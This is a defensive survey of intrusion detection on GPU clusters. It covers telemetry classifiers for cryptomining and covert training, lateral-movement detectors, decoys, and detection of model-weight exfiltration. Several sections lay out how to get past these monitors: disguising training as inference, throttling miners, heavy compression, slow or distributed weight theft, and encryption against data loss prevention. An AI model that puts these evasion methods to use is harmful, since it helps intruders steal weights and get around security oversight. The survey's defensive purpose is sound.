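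An analyst who knows what kind of computation a job is running cannot tell from that alone who started it or whether they had permission. For example, when a researcher mined bitcoin on two universities' supercomputers, an analyst could not have used resource-use readings to distinguish him from an intruder using his password.

### How readings become a verdict

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simple example of the usual method. Its dataset covers 3,430 jobs from a cluster at MIT, each training one of 26 neural network designs. For each GPU, it contains about a minute of readings from seven sensors, which measured load, memory use, temperature and power. Each sample has 540 readings per sensor, or 3,780 numbers in total.

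These raw numbers depend on when the recording began, so two samples of the same job can look quite different. Tang and colleagues therefore reduced each sample to 28 features, or summary numbers. Seven describe how much each sensor's readings varied, and the other 21 describe how closely each pair of sensors rose and fell together.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to predict the kind of job from its features. The best was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features to reach an answer, and the forest returns the most common one. It identified the right design for 93% of samples from the middle of a job but only 82% of those from the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin with similar steps, such as loading data.

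The share of trees that vote for a label can serve as a score, and the operator sets the threshold for an alert. But a classifier like this can only assign labels it was trained on. All 26 labels in this test were neural networks, so it would have labeled a cryptocurrency miner as one of them.

### Early work on supercomputers and miners

The bitcoin case was one reason Copos and Peisert tried to identify programs from electricity use alone in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020). In work from 2015 to 2017, they put one power sensor on a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. When a program ran alone on the rack, their classifier identified three scientific programs perfectly but recognized only 3% of the samples of another. Average accuracy fell as they added other programs' power use to the recordings, but programs that drew a lot of power remained easy to recognize.

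Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to recognize than most programs because it keeps repeating one calculation. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) collected 1,100 samples of mining and other heavy programs on two laptops. They used counters in the main processor that record events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. Five seconds of readings were enough to separate mining from the other programs almost perfectly. They assumed that a miner would not slow down to avoid detection, because that would reduce the profit.

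Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, studied mining software on a single consumer GPU. The software filled almost all of the GPU's memory and kept its load nearly constant at about 92%. A detector based on these signs caught eight of ten other miner configurations. It also flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark that loaded the GPU in much the same way. Tanana did not test AI training, which can also keep a GPU busy for weeks, and did not establish whether the detector could find a miner running alongside a training job.

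Tanana also describes MagTracer, a 2023 system that detects mining from the magnetic field around a GPU. It caught more than 98% of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. An intruder with full control of the server cannot alter an outside sensor, but each machine needs one installed.

### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already supply. Their data covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training samples and mistook 3.06% of the other samples for training.

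The classifier is meant for regulators who want to find unreported training. A SOC that protects a training cluster has nearly the opposite problem, because training is normal there and anything else may deserve a look. If the SOC investigated every job that the classifier did not label as training, 1,000 genuine training jobs a day would cause about 11 false alerts, assuming one verdict per job. An alert would also not distinguish mining from inference or video processing, since the classifier groups them together.

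Yang and Adámek (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that the built-in sensor on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 measures power during only 25% of the running time. Built-in readings also pass through software on the node, where an intruder with root may be able to falsify them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The probe took about 10 million readings a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of training disguised as inference. The ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

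The researchers computed 30 features from each recording, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. One random forest classified workloads as AI or non-AI, and a second classified the AI workloads as training or inference. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the GPU's power draw briefly drops. Inference has no such step. The differences in power develop slowly enough that the classifier was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 as many readings, which suggests that a cheaper probe might be enough.

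Both research teams also tested deliberate disguise, which lowered detection rates, to below 50% in the hardest cases. Training the classifier on disguised examples recovered much of the loss, but less when the method of disguise was new to it. Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases for which Gargiulo and Kulp report a slowdown. This would be a heavy burden for someone hiding a months-long training run, but a thief who needs to copy the weights only once can do so slowly.

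### A simulated theft of weights

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) went beyond training and mining by simulating the covert copying of weights. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, they propose a security chip that would sit on top of an AI processor in devices such as cameras and vehicles. To test the idea, they sampled 20 metrics ten times a second on NVIDIA L40S GPUs in a university cluster. They recorded six workloads for five minutes each, including an idle GPU, training, inference and a program that imitated mining.

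For the simulated theft, a program repeatedly copied one gigabyte from the GPU's memory to the server's main memory. The GPU's processing cores were not computing anything, so it drew only 34 watts, compared with 45 when idle and 349 during training. The counter for outgoing data showed 603 kilobytes a second, close to the 627 recorded during inference. Benda and colleagues conclude that very low power combined with raised traffic identifies the copying, though neither reading is enough alone.

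However, the traffic figure does not fit the experiment. At 603 kilobytes a second, the GPU would have sent about 181 megabytes in five minutes, less than a fifth of one copy. Either the counter missed most of the traffic or the copying program hardly ran, so a SOC should not rely on these readings to recognize real thefts.

The imitation miner is also a doubtful stand-in for real mining software. GPU load was recorded as 0% while the imitation ran, but the mining software in Tanana's initial experiments never used less than 85%. A rule based on the imitation would have missed those miners. The study gives no detection or false positive rates, and Benda and colleagues acknowledge that hardware counters may miss quiet theft of data.

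### Measuring a GPU by giving it work

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what an inspector could learn without trusting the server or the GPU's own readings. The inspector sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which takes longer if another program is using the GPU. On an NVIDIA T4, a small language model running at the same time caused a moderate delay, and a larger one caused a longer delay.

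A second test checks memory. The inspector places 60 gigabytes of random data in the memory of an H100 and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs the data. If someone has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved.

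These tests can reveal that a GPU is doing other work but not what the work is. Monfared and colleagues say the results do not prove what a GPU ran, and they did not measure how often the tests would be wrong. The memory test also occupies most of an H100's memory, so a SOC could not use it during a large training job, but it would suit GPUs that are supposed to be idle.

### A miner that holds back

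A detector that looks for a constantly busy GPU may miss a miner that works more slowly or less steadily. The two configurations that Tanana's detector missed varied their GPU load. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the miners capped processor and GPU use at about 60%, according to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*.

Gangwal and colleagues were right that a miner who holds back earns less, but someone who steals computing time can accept a smaller profit. At $3 to $4 an hour for each GPU, 60% of an eight-GPU server is still worth about $350 to $460 a day.

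*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detection worsens when miners limit their processor use. It used F1, a score that combines precision with the share of miners found. A detector based on processor use scored 98% when miners used half or more of the processor, but 33% when they used a quarter or less. The CryptoGuard detector, which uses eBPF to record patterns of system calls, scored about 98% at every level of processor use. A slow miner still has to communicate with other machines to collect work and return results, so its system calls can reveal it even when its processor use does not.

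These tests compared miners with web servers and databases, so a SOC would have to repeat them with AI jobs. Comparing GPU load with the scheduler's records, much as Kadel and colleagues did with power, could reveal even a slow miner if it runs outside the scheduler. To detect a miner submitted as an ordinary job, the SOC would need other evidence, such as system calls or connections to a known mining service.

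### A thief who runs an ordinary evaluation

Suppose an employee has permission to evaluate an unreleased model by running it on test questions. Her job loads the model into GPU memory, which requires reading every weight. A classifier correctly labels the job as inference, but the GPU would do the same calculations if she also intended to steal the weights.

A more accurate classifier would not distinguish an honest evaluation job from one run by someone stealing the weights, because both produce the same readings. The theft happens when the thief sends the weights elsewhere, which does not require a GPU. The thief could even skip the evaluation and copy the checkpoint file using only the node's CPU and network card, in which case the GPU would look idle.

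Resource use could still expose a job that does not match its description. If a user submits a job as training and it reads a terabyte while its GPUs are idle, an analyst has reason to investigate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to an H200, using electrical current to check what its operator says it is running. An evaluation job that really evaluates the model would pass such a check, even if a thief submitted it. To catch the thief, the SOC needs records of who opened the file and what left the node.

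### From one GPU to a shared cluster

A laboratory test can show that two programs leave different traces when each runs alone on a GPU, but the traces mix when programs share one. Benda and colleagues had to switch to exclusive use of their GPU because other users' jobs made it show a load of 99% when it was supposedly idle. *eACGM* (2025), a system for finding faults, was only 65% accurate at spotting abnormal readings when several processes competed for the same GPUs. Large training jobs normally have their GPUs to themselves, so mixing is mainly a problem where small jobs share them.

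Differences in hardware can also reduce accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, accuracy exceeded 99%. Gargiulo and Kulp's results come from one H200, so they may not carry over to other GPUs without more data. According to *Seeing is believing* (2025), fault detectors that learn what is normal for each system may suit clusters of identical nodes but do not work well in clouds with many kinds of hardware.

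The larger uncertainty is which programs people run. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were mostly short routines such as sorting and multiplying matrices, and none was a cryptocurrency miner. The inference jobs they recorded processed text but, unlike a chatbot, did not generate any. Researchers on a real cluster also write new programs every week that no test set contains.

Broad categories work better for unfamiliar programs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses counters from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley, to sort real jobs by whether computing speed or memory speed limited them. Memory speed limited 81% of the jobs. But when a category contains most of a center's legitimate work, it is little help in finding an intruder.

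Some jobs may be easier to identify when they run on more GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several GPUs, even when they disguised it, partly because GPUs that train together exchange data in recognizable patterns. Their largest machine had eight GPUs, so the result may not hold for thousands. Before relying on a classifier, a center could run it silently on its own jobs for several weeks and have staff check a sample of the results. Staff should also run a few harmless test miners to measure how many miners the classifier misses, because a cluster with no known intrusions can only be used to measure false alerts.

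## Detecting movement from machine to machine

An intruder with a stolen login usually has to reach other machines, because the one that accepts logins typically doesn't store the checkpoints or control the jobs. Moving between machines doesn't require a GPU, so GPU readings may not change, but it often leaves records of logins and connections.

*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) defines lateral movement as using a compromised machine to access another in the same local network. First entry starts outside the network, and privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine the intruder already uses. Stakkato made a first entry by logging in to a center with a stolen password, then escalated privileges by becoming root through an unpatched flaw. Using a password captured there to log in to another machine at the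 same center would have been lateral movement.

Submitting a job is harder to classify. An intruder who submits one from a login node runs a program on other machines, which fits the definition. But the scheduler makes the connections, the account has permission to use the nodes, and a detector that relies on login records may have nothing to examine.

### Why movement looks normal on a cluster

Many detectors flag connections between machines that have never communicated before. If a job runs on 500 nodes and every node contacts every other, it connects 124,750 pairs. A cluster of 4,000 nodes has about 8 million possible pairs. After ten such jobs on randomly chosen nodes, about 85% of those pairs would still not have communicated, so the eleventh job would set off more than 100,000 alerts.

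Credentials also work in more places than they would in an office. Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* describes two intruders who used a stolen account at NERSC, a US research computing center. They created a new key without a passphrase in the user's home directory and authorized it there. Many machines shared that directory, so all of them accepted the key. The intruders logged in to 19 systems, each time with a valid key for the right account, but never became root.

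Programs on Kubernetes have credentials too. A service account is an identity for a program, and its token is often stored inside the program's container. Anyone who takes over the program can use the token to send requests to the central server. The network may also let them reach other programs. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications with lateral movement in mind and found 634 network misconfigurations.

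### Graphs of logins

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that looks for suspicious chains of logins. The researchers tested it on 784 million logins made over 15 months between machines in the corporate network of Dropbox, a file storage company. Filtering out routine records, such as print jobs and automatic synchronization, removed more than 99% of these and left 3.5 million logins.

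Hopper builds a graph in which each machine is a point and each login is an arrow labeled with the account and the time. It looks for chains of logins in which someone switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that the original user does not normally access.

Suppose an intruder on Alice's laptop logs in to a shared server as Alice, finds Bob's credentials there and uses them to log in to a second server. The second server records only a login by Bob. Hopper searches the previous 24 hours for logins to the shared server, finds Alice's and links the two logins into a chain that starts with Alice.

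If Bob did not log in to the shared server during those 24 hours, the switch is clear, and Hopper raises an alert if Alice has not used the second server in the past 30 days. If Bob did log in, either of them could have made the second login, so Hopper calculates how unusual the chain is. It counts the days on which people used the rarest connection before the switch, the rarest one after it, and any route from the first machine to the last. It raises an alert if the result ranks among the most suspicious of the past month. In the main test, the researchers allowed an average of five alerts a day for these unclear cases.

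Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks (94.5%) and raised about nine false alarms a day. An earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number of attacks. Dropbox's red team, employees who imitate attackers, carried out one of the attacks without guidance from the researchers, and Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious chain of logins that day. The researchers designed and simulated the other 326. All the attacks used logins to move between machines, so the 94.5% detection rate does not apply to an intruder who moves through a software flaw and leaves no login record. Hopper can analyze logins as they happen, which matters because the agents at Hugging Face spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

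#### Problems on a shared cluster

At Dropbox, more than 90% of machines received logins from ten or fewer others. A login node might receive them from hundreds. If 200 researchers use a login node within 24 hours, each login from that node to another machine has up to 200 possible origins. With a second shared machine in the chain, there could be 40,000. Ho and colleagues warn that so many possibilities could use too much memory and cause many false alarms. Even at Dropbox, gateway machines shared by administrators were a common source of false alarms.

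Hopper also depends on accounts having limited permissions. If a researcher's account can already read the checkpoints, an intruder who steals that account doesn't need to switch credentials, so Hopper raises no alert.

#### Results that did not hold up

Larroche retested three other graph-based detectors on data from a real office network at Los Alamos National Laboratory and from a simulated company network. All three did worse than their designers had reported. The measure was average precision, the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all levels of detection. On the Los Alamos data, the best detector, Argus, fell from 32% to 0.09%. On the simulated network, it fell from 81% to 3%, and to 0.01% when only lateral movement counted as an attack.

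Part of the difference came from the designers' choice of test data. They tested Argus only on logins that used one authentication protocol, NTLM, which the attackers in the Los Alamos data happened to use. This excluded many harmless logins that a SOC would have to examine. With all remote logins included, the test period contained 702 malicious events among about 370 million.

Larroche did not retest Hopper, but a center should be wary of any published detection rate until it has run the detector on its own unfiltered logs.

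### Combining weak signs over time

*Preemptive Intrusion Detection* (Cao, Badger and colleagues, 2015) describes AttackTagger, which judges a user's actions as a sequence. The study used records of 116 incidents from 2008 to 2013 at NCSA, a US supercomputing center.

In a May 2008 incident, intruders logged in with stolen credentials, gained root access and altered the SSH server to collect more passwords. The raw logs contained three relevant events: a remote login, the download of a source code file and a restart of the SSH server. A researcher could have caused the first two, and an administrator installing an update could have caused the third.

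AttackTagger labels the user benign, suspicious or malicious at each event. It uses a factor graph, a network of rules that connect events, labels and facts about the user. Each rule adds a point to any sequence of labels that fits it, and the sequence with the most points wins. A simplified version of the 2008 case has three rules:

- Downloading source code fits the label "suspicious".
- Restarting a system service fits the label "benign".
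- Restarting a system service when the previous label was "suspicious" fits the label "malicious".

The sequences "benign, suspicious, malicious" and "benign, suspicious, benign" each score two points, so these rules alone cannot decide between them. A further rule could break the tie by adding a point for "malicious" if the account has been compromised before. The full system had 65 rules, all with equal weight.

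The researchers based the rules on 51 incidents and tested them on the 65 later ones. AttackTagger identified 46 of 62 malicious users (74%), 41 of them before the harmful part of the attack. NCSA's staff had discovered all of these attacks only afterwards. AttackTagger also flagged 19 of 1,253 supposedly benign users, six of whom had in fact behaved maliciously. Seven of the 16 malicious users it missed had left only one or two events in the records.

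These results are probably better than a SOC would get from live logs. The researchers had raw logs for only five of the 65 test incidents. For the rest, they relied on reports written afterwards by analysts, who had already separated the relevant events from the thousands of irrelevant ones.

*Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2024), a later paper from the same research group, describes a testbed embedded in the live traffic of an NCSA supercomputer. The testbed is intended to show that defenders can stop attacks before data is lost. NCSA's *AICyberLake* project plans to give vetted researchers an anonymized stream of attack attempts on DeltaAI, an NCSA system, and on other centers' machines. The data will include incident reports, so researchers can check a detector's results. The project scheduled its general release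 for the second half of 2026.

### Recording what happens inside SSH sessions

A network monitor cannot read what a user types in an encrypted SSH session, so NERSC modified its SSH servers to send a copy of the decrypted keystrokes and screen output to a separate analysis system. Campbell acknowledges that the technique resembles the altered SSH programs that intruders use. Intruders used such programs in the Stakkato and Kobalos cases. According to Mellander and Campbell's *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment* (2011), NERSC presumed that hackers would obtain users' credentials and relied on responding quickly.

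Some of NERSC's rules raise an alert on a single piece of text, such as output from a known attack tool. Others match several commands that are harmless individually but suspicious together. In one session, the SSH server recorded every step as an intruder turned off the command history, created an oddly named directory, and downloaded and ran a program that failed to gain root privileges.

The system ran on about 350 machines, which together handled 52,000 logins a day. It helped NERSC identify about three dozen stolen accounts over nearly three years. Campbell does not report how many intruders it missed or how many false alarms it raised, so these cases show that it can work but not how reliably. A test script took 0.6% longer with the system running.

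This method intrudes more on privacy. NERSC warns users that it records most of their keystrokes, possibly including passwords. If a user connects onward to another institution, the recording may contain that institution's password too, which makes the archive worth stealing. The method also covers only SSH, so it does not record what a program does inside a scheduled job. An intruder with root could replace the modified SSH server with an ordinary one.

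### Decoy credentials and machines

A decoy credential is a password, key or token that no legitimate user or program needs. It might be a private key in a home directory that gives access only to a monitored server. A decoy machine imitates a real one but does no work. As with decoy model files, any use of either decoy deserves investigation, even if the intruder's account and commands look ordinary.

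Decoys on the internet mostly reveal attempts at first entry. The NCSA group imitated more than 65,000 servers and attracted 405 million attack attempts, according to ECE ILLINOIS. This helped NCSA block hostile addresses, but it is little evidence of how often a decoy would expose an intruder already inside. A decoy on the management network should receive almost no traffic, so a single connection could be a useful sign of lateral movement. At Fugaku, the intruder collected 430 credentials and tried some of them. A decoy key among them might have raised an early alert.

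Internal decoys can cause false alarms too. A vulnerability scanner may contact every address on a network, and a researcher's script may try every key in a directory. The SOC can exempt known scanners, but an intruder who takes over an exempt scanner could contact the decoys unnoticed.

### Checking connections against the job schedule

A cluster has an advantage over an office network because its scheduler keeps a list of who is using which nodes. A SOC can compare this list with the addresses and times in flow records. A connection between two compute nodes should belong to a job running on both, and a connection from a compute node to any other machine should go to an approved service, such as the file system. Any other connection raises an alert.

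Comparing connections with the job schedule solves the problem of unfamiliar pairs, because all 124,750 pairs in a 500-node job match the same entry. If several users share a node, the SOC needs to know which user's program opened a connection, which flow records do not include. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) cites a 2016 proposal for a user-based firewall, which addresses a similar problem. Slurm also has an optional module that refuses SSH logins to nodes where the user has no running job, so a center can block some of these connections instead of only reporting them.

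The rule needs a short grace period to reduce false alarms, since a connection may close a few seconds after its job ends or the clocks may be out of sync. The rule misses RDMA traffic over InfiniBand. It also does not flag an intruder who submits a job and communicates among that job's nodes, because the schedule lists them together. The rule is therefore most useful for catching connections between unrelated jobs or to the management network. None of the studies above measured how well it works.

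### Tests on Kubernetes and GPU clusters

In the Kubernetes audit log, requests made with a stolen token can look the same as an administrator's routine requests. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) identifies this lack of context as a problem for analysts who already suspect a compromised account. It also warns that alerts about commands run inside containers are likely to include several false alarms.

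*JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to supply the context by combining data on permissions with data on system activity. The system first identifies which risky permissions each program has, such as permission to read stored secrets. It has learned from controlled tests what system activity usually accompanies the use of each permission. It then flags activity that is unusual for a program, given the permissions the program appears to be using.

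The test covered 20,495 processes, files and other items, of which 1,535 (7.5%) were involved in attacks. JANUS found 57% of these and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless items. Only 27% of its alerts were correct, although this was the best precision of the six detectors compared. Attack items would normally be much rarer on a real cluster, so precision would fall further.

Evidence from a working cluster is less precise but suggests the same difficulty. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a Kubernetes cluster shared by scientists, where intruders ran cryptocurrency miners through poorly secured user services. Alerts about overloaded nodes were often caused by legitimate work, so the operators adopted Falco, which records the commands and containers involved.

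None of the detection rates in this section comes from a GPU training cluster. Hopper's rates come from an office network, Larroche's from one real and one simulated office network, AttackTagger's from incidents more than ten years old at a supercomputing center, and JANUS's from a Kubernetes test environment. A developer should treat these rates as reasons to try a method, not as forecasts of its performance.

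### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose an intruder steals a researcher's SSH key and uses it from another country. The intruder submits a job, contacts a server on the management network from one of the job's nodes, and logs in with an administrator's key that someone left in a readable directory. The table compares this intrusion with the researcher's own work from a conference abroad.

| Time | Event | What the intruder sets off | What the traveling researcher sets off |
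|---|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | The key opens a session from a new address | AttackTagger labels the account suspicious | The same label |
| 21:52 | A job starts on 16 nodes | Nothing, unless the commands typed over SSH match a rule | Nothing, unless her commands match a rule |
| 21:58 | Node 212 contacts a management server | The schedule rule raises an alert; so does the server if it is a decoy | Nothing, because her job contacts only its own nodes and approved services |
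| 22:03 | Node 212 logs in there as an administrator | Hopper can raise an alert if its graph includes job starts; a decoy key would raise one too | Nothing |

Hopper needs a change to work at the last step. The scheduler started the intruder's program on node 212, so no login connects the researcher's account to that node. When Hopper finds no earlier login to a server, it treats the account in the next login as belonging to the person who started the chain. Here it would attribute the whole chain to the administrator and so detect no switch of credentials. The SOC could correct this by adding each job start to the graph as a login by the researcher to that node.

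The first two steps do not distinguish an intruder from a traveling user. Cao and colleagues note that a remote login usually means the user is traveling, and they recommend monitoring a suspicious user more closely rather than disconnecting them. But one of their example rules labels a suspicious user malicious for downloading a file with a sensitive extension, and the sensitive extensions include those of ordinary source code. A researcher who logs in from a hotel and downloads a C program could lose her connection under that rule. On a cluster where people download code every day, the SOC would do better to reserve disconnection for stronger evidence, such as the contact with the management server at 21:58.

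## Detecting the theft of weights among large legitimate transfers

An intruder who can read a checkpoint still has to get it out of the cluster. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, but their theft stands out in network traffic only if the intruder copies them quickly or if little other data leaves by the same route.

### Theft, replication and imitation

Exfiltration means moving data out of an environment without permission. Authorized replication moves the same data, often with the same tools and to the same cloud provider. Developers replicate weights to back them up, to move a training run or to serve customers. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex services, so its weights have to reach more than one cloud.

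An analyst cannot distinguish theft from replication using traffic records alone. Replication differs in that someone with authority approved the copy and the data went to the approved destination. A SOC can check this only if it can search the approvals. A useful approval record would list the files, the destination, the account making the copy and the hours when the transfer will run.

Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights. The imitator sends the model many questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves the imitating model at high-risk tasks such as coding. If each transcript takes up 50 kilobytes, 10,000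 of them come to 500 megabytes, far less than the weights. A SOC would therefore look for distillation in the behavior of customer accounts rather than in traffic volume.

### How long a theft takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the connection's speed gives the shortest possible transfer time. At 100 gigabits per second, the copy takes 160 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 4.4 hours, and at 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, it takes 18.5 days.

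A patient intruder could spread the copy over 90 days, sending about 22 gigabytes a day. If the organization normally sends out 1 petabyte a day, the theft adds about 0.002% to its traffic, which is too little to see in a graph of the total.

Compression further reduces the amount of data a thief has to transfer. Developers commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their original size to save money, so an intruder may find a smaller copy already made. A thief can also accept compression that would be impractical for the owner, because a little more training can repair the damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a model can be compressed by replacing groups of weights with the closest entries from a short list of patterns, then retraining the result.

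Compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 56.5% to 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The table applies their figure and some others to the trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Daily volume over 90 days |
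|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 2 TB | 160 seconds | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 22 GB |
| 4 (a size used to run models) | 500 GB | 40 seconds | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5.6 GB |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 12 seconds | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 1.6 GB |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 0.14 GB |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic for the defender. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much data. The 0.1-bit figure comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

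Compressing the weights also takes computing time on the compromised machines, which a SOC might notice. The owner can train a model to resist compression, but in the tests this made the compressed copy only 3% to 10% more costly.

#### Stealing part of a model

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If they are right, stopping a transfer halfway may prevent most of the harm. But an intruder who keeps access can come back for the rest, so a SOC that sees 200 gigabytes leave should not assume that the theft has failed.

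An owner could make stolen fragments less useful by regularly rewriting the weights into a different but equivalent form, so that parts taken in different weeks do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could make a single layer usable again with few resources. Recovering the whole model looked much harder, but they did not show that it was impossible.

Some valuable assets are small. A company may adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, which is often only 10 to 200 megabytes. Research ideas can be smaller still, and RAND notes that they leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations and visible screens. The size of frontier weights therefore does not protect the knowledge of how to train them.

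### Volume, destination, timing and file access

To detect theft by traffic volume, a SOC needs separate baselines for individual machines and network exits, because a theft can be too small to notice against normal variation in the site's total. Suppose a site sends 1 petabyte a day, and that total normally varies by 5%, or 50 terabytes. Even if an intruder took all 2 terabytes of weights in one day, the increase would be a twenty-fifth of the usual variation. But if a particular GPU node normally sends 1 gigabyte a day to the internet, an extra 22 gigabytes from that node is easy to see.

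Detection also needs totals over long periods. A destination that receives 22 gigabytes a day may look ordinary on any one day, but after three months its total of about 2 terabytes would put it near the top of a list of new recipients. Detectors that continually relearn what is normal can miss a slow theft because it gradually becomes part of the baseline.

A transfer's destination can be stronger evidence of theft than its volume. A training node has little reason to contact a home internet connection or a server rented last week. Cloud storage is harder to judge, because the thief may use the same provider as the victim. A flow record shows the provider's address but usually not whose storage account received the data.

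Timing helps reveal theft when legitimate copies follow a pattern. A company might replicate weights after each release and back up checkpoints every Sunday. A large transfer on a Wednesday with no release would then need an explanation. Timing alone would not expose an intruder who waits for Sunday, but the SOC could also compare the amount sent with the backup's expected size.

File access records can link outbound traffic to the weights. A rule might raise an alert when a machine has opened a checkpoint in the past week and has sent more than 10 gigabytes to a destination with no approval on record. An uncompressed theft at 22 gigabytes a day would trigger the alert on the first day, and the compressed copy, at 1.6 gigabytes a day, would trigger it on the seventh. The number of false alarms would depend largely on how reliably staff record approved copies.

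The rule would miss a theft from an inference server, which runs the finished model for users. Such a server keeps the weights in memory for weeks, so a thief who controls it may not need to open the file.

#### What encryption and splitting hide

Data loss prevention software inspects outgoing files and blocks those it recognizes. It might recognize a checkpoint by a stored fingerprint, but compressing or encrypting the file changes the fingerprint. A proxy that decrypts web traffic can read an ordinary upload, but a file the thief encrypted beforehand still looks like random data. Blocking everything that looks random would also block compressed datasets and legitimate encrypted backups.

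A thief can evade limits on the size of a single file or connection by splitting the weights into pieces. If 2 terabytes are split into 20,000 equal pieces, each is only 100 megabytes. The SOC can still add up the bytes sent from one machine or to one destination, because encryption hides a transfer's contents but not its size, time or addresses.

A theft spread across many machines is the hardest to detect with these totals. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version in which 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights, or 200 megabytes for the 2-terabyte model. The seller in the unproven Tianjin case also claimed to have used many machines. Only a total for the whole cluster, or for a group of related destinations, would reveal such a theft.

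### Monitoring very fast connections

One petabyte a day is an average of 93 gigabits per second, nearly enough to fill a 100-gigabit connection. At full speed, such a connection carries about 8.3 million 1,500-byte packets per second, leaving 120 nanoseconds to examine each one. Recording all the traffic at that speed would take more than a petabyte of storage a day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at these speeds.

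A monitor can reduce its work by inspecting the first packets of each connection and only counting bytes after that. The first packets usually identify the protocol and often the name of the destination. Skipping the rest of an encrypted transfer loses little, because the monitor could not have read it.

On research networks, it is harder both to measure transfers and to decide whether one is theft. Their Science DMZs, which omit conventional firewalls to keep transfers fast, are built to send terabytes to outside collaborators, so a new destination may be a new partner. One precaution is to keep checkpoint directories off the data transfer nodes, so that users must request a separate export before weights can leave that way.

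A fast transfer also leaves an analyst no time to investigate. If a router reports on each open connection once a minute, 750 gigabytes can leave before the first report arrives, and the rest of the 2-terabyte model can follow in the next 100 seconds. The defense therefore has to work automatically or prevent such fast transfers.

### Caps on outbound traffic

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. It also works on encrypted or disguised data because it depends only on the amount. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts this kind of control with network taps, which copy the traffic's contents for inspection.

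In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping uploads from inference servers in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He predicted that over the lifetime of a lab's most powerful model, the servers running it would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model contains. If they send out 100 times the model's size over a year of service, a cap equal to the average traffic would force a thief to spend at least 3.65 days copying the weights, even if the thief used all the upload capacity the cap allowed. If they send out 1,000 times the model's size, the minimum falls to about nine hours.

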